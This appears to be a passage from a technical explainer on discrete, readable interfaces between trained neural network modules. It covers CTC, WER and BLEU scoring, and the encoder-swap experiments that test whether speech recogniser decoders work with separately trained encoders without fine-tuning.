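# Readable discrete interfaces between neural network modules, and whether they allow reuse without fine-tuning

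## Why trained modules are hard to reuse, and what a fixed vocabulary changes

Large neural network systems usually consist of several trained parts, or modules. In a speech recogniser, for example, one module processes sound and another writes text. What one module passes to the next is the interface between them. In most current systems, the interface is a stream of numbers that has no meaning outside the system that produced it, so people cannot read it and a module from another system usually cannot use it.

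One remedy is to fix the interface before training. The sending module must then express its output in units from a finite list that a person chose, such as the phonemes of English (the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another), fragments of words, or named concepts. Such an interface is a discrete bottleneck, because only information expressed in those units gets through. *Enforcing Encoder-Decoder Modularity in Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Dalmia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method of this kind for speech recognition. The idea came from software engineering, where a programmer can replace a library without rewriting the rest of the program because the library's inputs and outputs follow a published definition. Dalmia and colleagues wanted trained modules to be replaceable in the same way, and they wanted to check each module separately.

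### One speech recogniser, part by part

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper has a common layout, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains in detail. A preparatory step converts a 30-second recording into 3,000 frames, one every 10 milliseconds, each giving the energy in 128 frequency bands. The first module, the encoder, turns these frames into 1,500 vectors, one every 20 milliseconds, each containing 1,280 numbers. These vectors are hidden, meaning that they exist only inside the network and the training data doesn't specify what any number in them should be.

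The second module, the decoder, writes the transcript one unit at a time. At each step it takes the hidden vectors and the text so far, and assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, the fixed list of units it can choose from. Most entries are word pieces, meaning whole common words and fragments of rare ones. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, Google's translation system split "Jet makers feud" into J, et, makers, fe and ud. One algorithm for building the vocabulary starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the joined pair that most raises the probability of a large body of text, until the list reaches the size the designer wants, commonly 8,000 to 32,000 entries. Each entry has an embedding, a learned vector that represents it whenever it is used as input.

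A cross-attention layer connects the two modules. It multiplies H, the table of hidden vectors with one row per time step, by two learned weight matrices to get keys, $K = HW_K$, and values, $V = HW_V$. The decoder's current state supplies a query. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value goes into the next prediction. When the decoder is writing "makers", for example, most of the weight can fall on the part of the recording where someone says that word.

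Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gives each correct unit of the transcript, summed over the sentence. Corrections computed from the loss pass back through the decoder, the cross-attention layer and the encoder, and change all three at once. An end-to-end model is a system like this, whose parts pass hidden vectors to each other and are trained together on the final task.

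### Scoring transcripts and translations

The standard score for a recogniser is the word error rate, or WER. A program finds the smallest number of edits that turns the recogniser's output into a human reference transcript, and divides by the length of the reference:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{insertions} + \text{deletions}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example of a 13-word telephone utterance transcribed with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, a word error rate of 76.9%. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100%. If the speaker says only "dinner" and the recogniser writes "did in her", one substitution and two insertions against a single reference word give a rate of 300%. Strong systems around 2023 and 2024 reached about 1.4% on clean audiobook recordings, 5.8% on Switchboard (telephone conversations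 between strangers) and 11% on CallHome (calls between relatives and close friends).

Translation needs a more tolerant measure, since a sentence has many good translations. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed counting how many of the output's word sequences also occur in one or more human translations. They count single words and sequences of two, three and four words. A clipping rule stops an output from earning credit for the same match again and again: the output "the the the the the the the", set against "The cat is on the mat", scores 2/7 on single words, because the reference contains "the" only twice. With $p_n$ for the clipped share of matches of length n, c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference,

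$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right) \times \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \ln p_n\right)$$

The first factor penalises outputs that are too short. A 90-word output with a 100-word reference keeps about 89% of its score. The formula gives a number between 0 and 1, which most later papers multiply by 100, so "one BLEU point" means 0.01 on the original scale. Scores from different test sets are hard to compare. In the original paper, the same human translator scored 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two.

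### Why a decoder fits only its own encoder

The loss of an end-to-end model depends only on the final text, and many different sets of hidden vectors lead to exactly the same text. The algebra is short. Take any invertible matrix R, multiply the encoder's output by it, and multiply the decoder's weights by its inverse. The keys come out as

$$(HR)(R^{-1}W_K) = HW_K$$

and the values likewise, so every prediction is the same as before. In the simplest case R just shuffles the order of the 1,280 numbers. Nothing in the loss favours one order over another. Two training runs that start from different random weights can therefore end with two encoders that carry the same information in different positions, and each decoder will have learned only the positions its own encoder uses.

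That argument shows what the loss permits. Experiments show that training really does end up in different places. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, repeatedly trained a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits and then reconstructs them. They allowed only two hidden numbers per picture, so they could plot the results directly. The pictures landed in different places after each run, although the distances between them stayed roughly the same. The same authors compared the vectors that two well-known word-embedding models, FastText and Word2Vec, assign to about 20,000 shared words. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same word was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. (Those two models also differ in their training data, so chance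 in training is only part of the cause.)

The direct way to find out whether modules fit together is a swap test, which replaces one module with a separately trained one and measures the change in performance without further training. When Dalmia and colleagues swapped the encoders of two ordinary speech recognisers in 2019, the word error rate on Switchboard rose from 8.5% to more than 500%, even though the recognisers differed only in their random starting weights.

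The two encoders may still have learned related things. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reviews experiments with "stitching" layers, small layers that researchers train to connect the front of one network to the back of another. In those by Csiszárik and colleagues, a single affine layer (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) matched the representations of separately initialised image networks surprisingly well. Much of the incompatibility is therefore a difference of coordinates. Researchers still disagree about how simple that difference is. Moschella and colleagues think that the change of coordinates mostly preserves angles, while *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which compares five training runs of each of several image-compressing networks, challenges that explanation. Either way, a stitching layer needs data and training for each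 new pair of modules, and it leaves the hidden vectors as unreadable as before.

### What the older systems exchanged

Classical speech recognisers did not have this problem, because engineers trained their parts separately and connected them through symbols that people had chosen. Aalto University's *Speech Recognition*, a textbook chapter, lists the parts: an acoustic model with statistics on how each phoneme sounds, a language model with the probabilities of word sequences, and a search program, also called the decoder, which looks for the words that maximise P(sound | words) × P(words). Neural networks at first replaced one part. In the design that Stanford University's *ASR with neural nets* reproduces, a network estimates a phone (speech sound) label for each stretch of audio, and a separate search then converts the labels into words.

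A cascade is a chain of separately trained systems that pass on finished text or symbols. In speech translation, for example, a recogniser transcribes spoken German, and a text translator that has never processed sound turns the transcript into English. (The classical recogniser was a less strict chain, because its search could weigh several possible sounds against each other.) Anyone who knows German can check the transcript, and an engineer can replace either system. But the translator gets only the recogniser's single best guess, so it treats a misheard word as certain. The transcript also leaves out the tone of voice, and errors in the final translation never lead to corrections in the recogniser.

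End-to-end models remove those restrictions and need no intermediate labels, but they lose the readable interface and have less text to learn from. The decoder of an end-to-end speech recogniser learns the patterns of English only from recordings with transcripts. A separate language model can learn from plain text, which Jurafsky and Martin point out is far easier to find than text paired with speech. Dalmia and colleagues describe the older hybrids of neural networks and statistical models as modular by design but unable to learn end to end. They aimed to get both properties by training the modules together while making the encoder send probabilities over a fixed vocabulary instead of hidden vectors. This required a training signal for the encoder's output.

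### Connectionist temporal classification

A transcript lists the units in order but not the time at which each one occurs. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a loss that handles this by summing the probabilities of all possible timings. Alex Graves and colleagues published it in 2006, and *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains it step by step.

At every time step the encoder assigns a probability to each unit in the vocabulary and to one extra symbol, the blank, which means "no unit here". An alignment is a choice of one symbol per step. To turn an alignment into text, CTC first merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. Because merging comes first, a blank can separate repeated letters that belong in the text. The alignment d, i, n, n, e, r becomes "diner", but d, i, n, blank, n, e, r becomes "dinner". The encoder can also output blanks during silence.

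Suppose the vocabulary has only the units a and b, the recording has three steps, and the correct transcript is "ab". The encoder puts out these probabilities:

| Step | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each row is a marginal distribution: the probabilities of all units at one step, independently of the choices at other steps. Of the 27 possible alignments, five collapse to "ab". The probability of each is the product of its three entries, with "–" for the blank:

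| Alignment | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a a b | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.084 |
| a b b | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.210 |
| a – b | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.126 |
| a b – | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.105 |
| – a b | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.024 |

They sum to 0.549, which is the probability that this encoder assigns to "ab". The rest goes to other strings, above all to "b" alone (0.180) and "a" alone (0.141). In general, for a recording X, a transcript Y and the set $\mathcal{A}$ of alignments that collapse to Y, the loss is

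$$L_{\text{CTC}} = -\ln \sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

Here the loss is −ln 0.549, or about 0.60. If training raised the sum to 0.9, the loss would drop to about 0.11. The encoder can reach that sum with any mixture of the five timings, because the loss depends only on the sum.

Listing every alignment is practical only for small examples. For a transcript of U units without immediate repeats and a recording of T steps, the number of alignments is the binomial coefficient "T + U choose T − U". This is 5 for the example, but about 2 × 10⁴⁰ for 100 steps and 50 letters. Programs instead merge alignments that have reached the same point in the transcript. After step 2, a partial alignment that can still produce "ab" has either just output a (total probability 0.18), output a and then a blank (0.21), or already output b (0.35). All three can finish with b at step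 3, which contributes (0.18 + 0.21 + 0.35) × 0.6 = 0.444. The third can also finish with a blank, which adds 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105. The total is 0.549, as before.

The product in the formula assumes that, given the recording, the probability of a symbol doesn't depend on the symbols already chosen. *Graph Connectionist Temporal Classification for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) first writes out the exact version, which includes the earlier symbols, then drops them and marks the result as an approximation. The network's structure matches the formula, because the encoder computes the rows for all steps from the recording and never takes a chosen symbol as input. Since the whole recording is available, a step's probabilities can still reflect the sounds before and after it, but not which symbols were chosen at other steps.

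CTC cannot make its choice of one letter depend on another, which is a weakness in a complete recogniser. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A", which can be transcribed as either "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is A, the next should almost certainly be A too, but CTC cannot take that into account. The same property is useful at an interface between modules. Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues (2022) argue in *LegoNN* that it makes the encoder's output depend on the input alone, which leaves the decoder to compose a plausible sentence and clearly separates the two modules' functions. Hannun similarly notes that an engineer moving a recogniser from calls between friends to customer support can keep the CTC model and replace only the language model, because the sounds are much the same but the language differs.

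CTC also requires the output to follow the order of the input. Hannun calls this a deal-breaker for translation, where a late word in one language may correspond to an early word in the other. Dalmia and colleagues reply that an encoder inside a larger system does not have to solve the whole problem, because the decoder can rearrange rough output that is in the wrong order. Their reply seems right in principle, though the decoder has to do more of the work in translation than in speech recognition.

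Many earlier recognisers also used CTC, as a second loss to speed up early training. Those systems are no more modular than others, because their decoders still receive the hidden vectors. The newer design is more modular because its decoder receives only the CTC probabilities.

### Discrete units and grounded units

A finite set of units does not by itself make an interface readable. HuBERT, a speech encoder that learns from recordings without transcripts, assigns one of 500 numbers to every 20 milliseconds of speech, but nobody chose what each number means. Its developers first summarised each short stretch of audio as 39 numbers and sorted the stretches into 100 clusters using k-means, which groups nearby vectors together. They trained the network to predict the cluster numbers of masked stretches, then clustered its internal vectors into 500 groups and trained it again. Because the clustering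 starts from random points, a second run can draw the boundaries elsewhere and will number the groups differently. A person can study afterwards which sounds tend to fall into, for example, cluster 212, and may find a clear pattern, but another system will have the same cluster 212 only if it copies the list of clusters.

Phonemes and word pieces can give a module's outputs a fixed meaning, but only if training ties each output to its unit. This is called grounding, and CTC does it by comparing the output with labelled transcripts. The labels are essential, because an output named "cat" carries no information about cats unless training rewards the encoder for using it that way. Dalmia and colleagues also trained a translation model whose encoder produced probabilities over the same vocabulary but had no CTC loss of its own. The model translated well, but failed completely when they swapped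 in another encoder.

Grounding is useful even to someone who never exchanges a module. Because the encoder's output is in the same units as the transcript, an engineer can compute a WER for the encoder alone and see how much the decoder improves on it. A drawback is that spelling-based units keep the words but suppress the speaker's identity, rhythm and emotion. Learned codes like HuBERT's retain some of these but, according to Dalmia and colleagues, cannot feed a system that works only with text. Readability is also a matter of degree. If the decoder receives full probabilities over several thousand word pieces at every step, a person who reads off the most likely piece sees only a small part of its input.

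### Three meanings of reuse without fine-tuning

Reusing a module without fine-tuning means keeping it unchanged, or frozen, in a new system. Engineers may still train other parts of that system. For example, they may train a new encoder from scratch so that an existing decoder can serve a new purpose, in which case only the decoder counts as reused. Within this definition, researchers have meant three different things by reuse.

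The least demanding form of reuse is exchanging modules between models for the same task. The encoder of one recogniser is combined with the decoder of another that shares its vocabulary. Dalmia and colleagues test this with models that differ in their random starting weights, with models of different architecture and size, and with encoders trained without a decoder. In each case the decoder was trained on output from an encoder that did the same task, so that output contained the same kinds of mistakes, such as one vowel in place of a similar one.

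Reusing a module from another task is harder. A decoder that learned to write English in a German-to-English translation system might also help translate from Romanian or transcribe English speech. It has trained on this kind of interface, but the new encoder makes different mistakes and may output many more steps per sentence. The designer must also choose a vocabulary for both tasks before training either module. A vocabulary that suits one task can suit another badly. Dalmia and colleagues give the example of phoneme sets designed for audiobooks, which may not be the best fit for conversation, with its hesitations and false starts.

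The third meaning of reuse is using a receiver that never trained on the interface. For example, a language model trained only on text can help a CTC recogniser. The recogniser proposes candidate transcripts, the language model assigns each a probability, and the system picks the candidate with the best weighted sum of the recogniser's and language model's log-probabilities. The language model needs no adjustment because the transcripts are ordinary text, but it also can't learn which errors the encoder tends to make. Dalmia and colleagues compared a language model with a decoder trained on the encoder's probabilities, using the same training data for both. On Switchboard, the language model combined with their CTC encoders had a WER of 9.1%, compared with 8.4% for the decoder. This kind of reuse works only if the receiver has already learned the units from other data, so it is possible with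 word pieces but not with HuBERT's cluster numbers.

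## Exchanging speech encoders between separately trained recognisers

Dalmia and colleagues began with the least demanding kind of reuse, exchanging encoders between two recognisers for the same task. In 2019 they trained models only on Switchboard, using 300 hours of transcribed telephone calls, and tested them on both Switchboard and CallHome. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026) describes CallHome as the harder test because its callers are friends and relatives, who interrupt each other and change the subject more often than the strangers in Switchboard, who were assigned a topic.

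Every model had 16 transformer blocks in the encoder and 6 in the decoder. (A transformer block is a group of layers in which each position in a sequence can take in information from the other positions.) The vocabularies had either 100 word pieces, mostly letters and short fragments, or 2,000. On Switchboard, an encoder trained alone with CTC had a WER of 11.2% with 100 word pieces and 12.6% with 2,000, whereas ordinary encoder-decoder models had 9.6% with 100 and 8.5% with 2,000. A designer can therefore choose a short vocabulary for the interface and a longer one for the final text. The modular models' encoder scores suggest that they used the short vocabulary at the interface.

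### Ordinary recognisers after a swap

When two ordinary recognisers with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights) exchanged encoders, the Switchboard WER rose from 8.5% to 569.0% in one combination and 597.2% in the other. On CallHome, the WERs for the two combinations were 892.0% and 759.3%. The decoders must have written far too many words, because substitutions and deletions together cannot exceed the number of words in the reference. A WER of 569% therefore requires at least 4.69 extra words for every reference word.

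Dalmia and colleagues repeated the swap with models that had an auxiliary CTC loss, which uses an extra output layer with weights $W_o$ to convert the hidden vectors H into unit probabilities. These were the best ordinary recognisers, with error rates of 7.8% and 7.9%. But their decoders still received H, and after the swap their error rates rose to 850.5% and 747.4%.

The same algebra that explains the misfit of ordinary decoders explains why the extra loss didn't help. If an invertible matrix R changes the encoder's coordinates, the output layer can undo the change just as the decoder can:

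$$(HR)(R^{-1}W_o) = HW_o$$

The CTC loss has the same value in both coordinate systems, so it trains the encoder to include the right units in H but doesn't determine which coordinates represent them.

### Three ways to feed probabilities to a decoder

In the modular models, only the probabilities cross the interface. The encoder's last layer computes a score $z_t(v)$ for each unit v at time step t, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

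$$p_t(v) = \frac{\exp z_t(v)}{\sum_u \exp z_t(u)}$$

Training minimises the CTC loss on these probabilities plus the decoder's loss on the final text. The decoder needs a new first layer because it receives a list of probabilities instead of a hidden vector. Dalmia and colleagues tried three designs for this layer. Each has an embedding $\mathbf{e}_v$ for every unit at the interface and produces one vector $\mathbf{h}_t$ per time step.

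The weighted-embedding input, which the paper abbreviates as WEmb, averages the embeddings of all units according to their probabilities:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

If the encoder gives "m" a probability of 0.9 and "n" a probability of 0.1, the result is nine tenths of the vector for "m" plus one tenth of the vector for "n".

The ranked-list input, or BeamConv, ignores the size of the probabilities. It takes the k most probable units in order, looks up their embeddings and multiplies each by a learned matrix $A_j$ that belongs to its place in the list. With $r_t(j)$ for the unit in place j,

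$$\mathbf{h}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{e}_{r_t(j)}\,A_j$$

The layer can process "n" differently when it is ranked second than when it is ranked fifth, but its input doesn't show whether the top-ranked unit had a probability of 0.99 or 0.40.

The log-probability input, WLogEmb, is the weighted-embedding input with each probability replaced by its logarithm:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \sum_v \ln p_t(v)\,\mathbf{e}_v$$

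Dalmia and colleagues added the logarithm to let more of the encoder's information through, because softmax pushes the probabilities of most units so close to zero that they hardly affect a weighted average.

The remaining steps are the same in all three designs. The layer adds a code for the position of each time step, and an attention layer combines information from the whole recording. The result replaces H in the cross-attention. The first operation can also cover a window of three or five neighbouring steps instead of one, which lets the decoder learn which units an encoder tends to confuse.

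The designs also differ in how they train. A small change in a probability changes the weighted average, and changes the log-probability input even more, so gradients from the decoder's loss can pass back into the encoder. A ranked list stays the same until two units change places. Dalmia and colleagues' 2022 follow-up, LegoNN, therefore describes the ranked-list design as isolating the modules from each other's gradients. The encoder then learns only from the CTC loss, so the model is not end-to-end in the strict sense.

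### Which swaps worked

The table gives the WER of several decoders from the 2019 study, first with the encoder each was trained with and then with an encoder from another model. Each cell gives the Switchboard WER first and the CallHome WER second.

| Input of the decoder | Source of the new encoder | Own encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Ranked-list model | 8.4 / 17.6 | 8.6 / 17.8 |
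| Weighted embedding | Weighted-embedding model | 8.7 / 17.9 | 9.0 / 18.3 |
| Log-probability | Log-probability model | 8.0 / 16.4 | 61.4 / 60.1 |
| Weighted embedding | Ranked-list model | 8.7 / 17.9 | 8.4 / 17.2 |
| Ranked list | Weighted-embedding model | 8.3 / 17.6 | 8.7 / 18.4 |
| Weighted embedding | Log-probability model | 8.7 / 17.9 | 8.7 / 17.9 |
| Ranked list | Log-probability model | 8.4 / 17.5 | 8.3 / 17.3 |
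| Log-probability | Weighted-embedding model | 7.8 / 17.4 | 96.3 / 265.1 |
| Log-probability | Ranked-list model | 8.0 / 16.4 | 85.0 / 112.5 |

Decoders with a weighted-embedding or ranked-list input worked with every encoder they received. In ten of the twelve reported swaps into such decoders, the Switchboard error rate changed by 0.4 points or less, and sometimes improved. The other two swaps, both between ranked-list models, raised it by a full point (8.7% to 9.7% and 8.3% to 9.3%). Dalmia and colleagues write that performance does not degrade, which is a slight overstatement, but a one-point loss is tiny compared with the collapse of the ordinary models.

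This modularity caused little loss of accuracy. The best modular model had a WER of 8.3% on Switchboard and 17.6% on CallHome, against 8.5% and 17.7% for the ordinary recogniser. With the auxiliary CTC loss, the ordinary recogniser reached 7.8% on Switchboard, half a point better than the modular model. In the follow-up, which averages three seeds, the Switchboard WER was 8.4% with the weighted-embedding input, 8.5% with the ranked list and 8.5% for the ordinary recogniser, so neither modular version was measurably worse than the ordinary recogniser without the auxiliary loss.

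The log-probability models were the most accurate of the modular designs, with error rates of 8.0% for a three-step window and 7.7% for a five-step window. But when two of them exchanged encoders, the error rate rose to 61.4% in one direction and 55.2% in the other.

In the mixed pairings, an encoder from a log-probability model worked well with a weighted-embedding decoder (8.7%) and with a ranked-list decoder (8.3%), so its probabilities for the likely units must have been sound. Swaps failed only when a log-probability decoder was paired with an encoder it had not trained with, whatever kind of model that encoder came from. Dalmia and colleagues conclude that this decoder had come to rely on the pattern of errors among the units its original encoder scored as least likely.

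### How unlikely units carry a private signal

Suppose two encoders process the same moment of speech, in which the speaker says "m", and the vocabulary has only four units.

| Unit | Encoder A | Encoder B | Logarithm for A | Logarithm for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| n | 0.09 | 0.09 | −2.41 | −2.41 |
| b | 0.009 | 0.00999 | −4.71 | −4.61 |
| d | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −6.91 | −11.51 |

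The two encoders produce similar probabilities, with "m" fairly likely, "n" possible and the rest very unlikely. To compare the three inputs, suppose the embeddings of "m", "n", "b" and "d" are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weighted average is then 1.111 for encoder A and 1.110 for encoder B, and the ranked list is m, n, b, d for both. The log-probability input is −46.7 for A and −64.8 for B. Almost all of that gap comes from "d", whose log-probabilities differ by 4.6, although neither encoder gives it a probability above 0.001.

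The probabilities and their logarithms contain the same information, but the decoder receives it on a different scale. A unit with a probability of 0.001 contributes a thousandth of its embedding to an average weighted by probability, but in a sum weighted by log probability it contributes more than the unit the encoder chose, because its logarithm is further from zero.

Training does little to make the two encoders agree on the probability of "d". The CTC loss for a recording uses only the probabilities of the blank and of the units in its transcript. If the transcript contains neither "b" nor "d", their probabilities affect the loss only through their total, which reduces the probability left for the blank and the other units. Encoders A and B both assign the pair a total of 0.01, so their loss is the same. The loss doesn't constrain how that 0.01 is divided, just as it doesn't constrain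 the order of numbers in a hidden vector, so two training runs can divide it differently.

The link with hidden vectors is in fact closer than a comparison. Each score is the product of the hidden vector $H_t$ and a column of output weights $\mathbf{w}_v$, and the logarithm of a softmax is the score minus a number $c_t$ that is the same for all units. Substituting this into the log-probability input gives

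$$\mathbf{h}_t = \sum_v (H_t \mathbf{w}_v - c_t)\,\mathbf{e}_v = H_t M - c_t\,\mathbf{s}, \qquad M = \sum_v \mathbf{w}_v \mathbf{e}_v, \quad \mathbf{s} = \sum_v \mathbf{e}_v$$

M and $\mathbf{s}$ are the same at every step, so apart from the term with $c_t$, the decoder receives the encoder's hidden vector after one matrix multiplication, as an ordinary decoder does when it computes keys and values. The units still have names, but the decoder can use information beyond what the names mean. The vocabulary size limits how much information passes. With 100 word pieces and a blank, about 100 independent numbers get through at each step, while the hidden vectors in these models have 1,024. With 2,000 units, the whole hidden vector could in principle pass.

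Later research on language models found the same relation. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that a model's log-probabilities, once centred on zero, are a linear function of its last hidden state. Normalisation inside the model also forces them onto the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse specific to that model. The researchers took outputs from four openly available models, adjusted each to resemble the others as closely as a linear correction allows, and measured the distance to each model's ellipse. The true source's ellipse was always closest, by several orders of magnitude. They could also tell the finished version of one model from the last checkpoint saved before it. A single prediction step is enough to identify the model if it includes the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

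An identifiable signature doesn't mean that a decoder will come to depend on it. The failed swaps of 2019 are the evidence for that.

A small experiment in *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) supports the idea that unlikely units carry information. The researchers took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared a language model's next-word probabilities before and after. A measure that gives most weight to likely words can fall to zero further from the changed word, but a bit-by-bit comparison of the stored numbers still showed differences far into the text. Much of the remaining information about the earlier word was in the probabilities of words the model was very unlikely to choose.

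The 2019 results do not show how the signal got into the encoder's output. Corrections from a log-probability decoder reach the encoder, so joint training may have taught the encoder to place useful details among the unlikely units. Alternatively, the encoder may have produced the pattern without those corrections, and the decoder learned to use it. Training a log-probability decoder on a frozen encoder could separate these explanations, but Dalmia and colleagues ran such an experiment only for the other two inputs.

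### Measuring, upgrading and freezing the encoder

The next table compares the encoder's own WER, based on its most likely unit at each step, with the WERs of complete systems. The third column shows results for the jointly trained model, and the fourth for the same decoder with an upgraded encoder. The fifth shows results for a new decoder that Dalmia and colleagues trained on a frozen encoder. Switchboard again comes before CallHome.

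| Input of the decoder | Encoder alone | Trained together | With upgraded encoder | New decoder, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list, 10 units, 1 step | 11.0 / 21.7 | 8.3 / 17.6 | 8.7 / 16.6 | 9.5 / 18.6 |
| Ranked list, 50 units, 3 steps | 11.5 / 21.7 | 9.9 / 17.0 | 9.3 / 16.4 | 10.6 / 17.8 |
| Weighted embedding, 1 step | 12.2 / 23.1 | 8.7 / 18.0 | 8.9 / 17.8 | 17.3 / 27.4 |
| Weighted embedding, 5 steps | 12.0 / 23.0 | 8.4 / 17.9 | 8.8 / 17.4 | 12.2 / 17.9 |

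In the first row, the decoder removes about a quarter of the encoder's errors on Switchboard. When the window covered one step, the length of the ranked list made little difference. Lists of 10, 20 and 50 units gave Switchboard scores of 8.3%, 8.4% and 8.4%. A person could read ten named units per step without much trouble, and in this task those ten contained nearly all the information the decoder could use.

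On their own, the encoders of the weighted-embedding models scored around 12%, about one point worse than an encoder trained with CTC alone (11.2%). The ranked-list encoders, which get no corrections from the decoder, stayed close to 11.2%. The gap looks like a side effect of joint training, in which the decoder's corrections may push the encoder to adjust its probabilities in ways that help the decoder but make the top choice less reliable. The log-probability encoders also receive such corrections, yet they scored between 10.9% and 11.1%. This may be because their extra information sits in tiny probabilities that never affect the top choice, though no experiment in the study tests this directly.

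For the upgrade, Dalmia and colleagues trained a separate encoder with the CTC loss for longer and plugged it into four existing systems without any further training. On its own, the new encoder scored 11.2% on Switchboard and 21.1% on CallHome. All four systems improved on CallHome, by between 0.2 and 1.0 points, but three got worse on Switchboard. These included the two weighted-embedding systems, which lost 0.2 and 0.4 points even though the new encoder was about a point better than their old one. So the exchange worked, but a better encoder score didn't guarantee a better system. These decoders seem to work slightly better with the encoders they were trained with.

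The frozen-encoder experiment was meant to simulate a team that inherits a finished encoder and builds a decoder for it. The encoder alone had error rates of 11.2% on Switchboard and 21.7% on CallHome. With a ranked list as input, the new decoder improved on these results but did worse than the jointly trained version. With a one-step weighted-embedding input, the Switchboard error rate rose to 17.3%, much worse than the encoder alone. A five-step window fixed the problem on CallHome, but the Switchboard error rate was still 12.2%.

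Dalmia and colleagues attribute the loss to a lack of variety in the decoder's training input. During training they masked random parts of the recordings, a standard way to get more varied examples from the same data. A finished encoder has learned to give nearly the same output despite the masking, so its decoder benefits little from it. The loss may also arise because the frozen encoder has already trained on the same recordings, and is probably more accurate and more confident on them than on new speech. A decoder given exact probabilities could learn to rely on them too much, whereas a ranked list doesn't show how confident the encoder is. A jointly trained decoder avoids part of the problem because it also gets the encoder's rough output from early in training.

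Interchangeable parts also make it easy to build an ensemble, a system that combines the predictions of several models. Two encoders and two decoders give four working recognisers, and three of each give nine. In the study, a ranked-list model had error rates of 8.3% on Switchboard and 17.6% on CallHome, and a weighted-embedding model had 8.7% and 18.0%. Together they scored 7.7% and 16.1%. Adding the two recognisers made by swapping their encoders left the Switchboard score at 7.7% and lowered CallHome to 15.8%. The gain is modest, presumably because the extra recognisers contain no new parts.

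Averaging the probabilities of several encoders and passing the result to a single decoder can greatly increase errors. Kurata and Audhkhasi (2019) found this with the same 300 hours of speech in *Guiding CTC Posterior Spike Timings for Improved Posterior Fusion and Knowledge Distillation*. CTC models give most steps to the blank and mark each unit with a short spike of probability. The loss allows many timings, so models with different seeds put their spikes at different steps. Models whose units were whole words had an average WER of 14.9%, but averaging the probabilities of four of them step by step gave 48.2%. Training the models to follow the timing of a shared guide model reduced the WER from averaging to 11.7%.

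In the swap test, encoders trained from different seeds probably differed in timing as well as in their outputs for unlikely units, and the modular decoders worked despite both differences. Cross-attention is a likely reason, since it can find a unit that appears a few steps earlier or later than usual.

### What a change of seed leaves untested

Most entries in the 2019 tables come from single models, and the differences between inputs are often no larger than the differences between seeds. For example, two ranked-list models with the same settings scored 8.7% and 9.2%. In the follow-up, Dalmia and colleagues got firmer results by averaging over every combination of encoders and decoders from three seeds, and performance barely changed in swaps between seeds or between architectures. They describe using encoders that never trained with a decoder as the most demanding condition, and found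 the ranked list more robust than the weighted embedding for reuse within one task.

The encoders in all these Switchboard tests were trained on the same recordings and transcripts, so they probably make similar mistakes. A successful swap is therefore weak evidence that an encoder trained on a different accent, medical dictation or another language could also be swapped in. CallHome is only a mild test of such a change, because the speech is unfamiliar but both modules were still trained on the same data. The ranking of the inputs can change too. In the follow-up, the weighted embedding was the safer choice for reuse across tasks because the units near the top of the list differed too much between tasks.

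The recognisers were also accurate for their time, but better ones soon followed. A model in *Bilevel Joint Unsupervised and Supervised Training for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) had error rates of 7.4% and 15.0% with the same 300 hours of transcribed speech, and another reached 5.8% and 10.5% by also using 2,000 hours of speech without transcripts. The 2019 swaps do not show whether a more accurate encoder and decoder would depend on each other more or less.

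A successful swap shows that the decoder does not need anything beyond the public meaning of the units, but it does not prove that the decoder uses nothing else. A decoder can adapt to the particular module that supplies its input even when the interface is plain text. *Lego-Features* (Botros, Prabhavalkar and colleagues, 2023) trained a decoder to write a final transcript from several candidate transcripts proposed by a first recogniser. Replacing the first recogniser with a retrained copy raised the WER from 5.4% to 6.3%. Botros and colleagues suspect that each copy favours certain word sequences and that the decoder had adapted to those of one copy.

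Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a stronger example of a receiver that depends on the shape of the probabilities. In *Multilingual TASU*, they connect a speech encoder with a CTC output to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The connecting layer computes a probability-weighted sum of unit vectors, as the weighted-embedding input does. To reduce the need for transcribed speech, they first trained the system on artificial probabilities made from text alone. For each word piece of a sentence, they gave the correct unit between 80% and 100% of the probability and spread the rest evenly over the vocabulary, with occasional deletions and repetitions to imitate errors.

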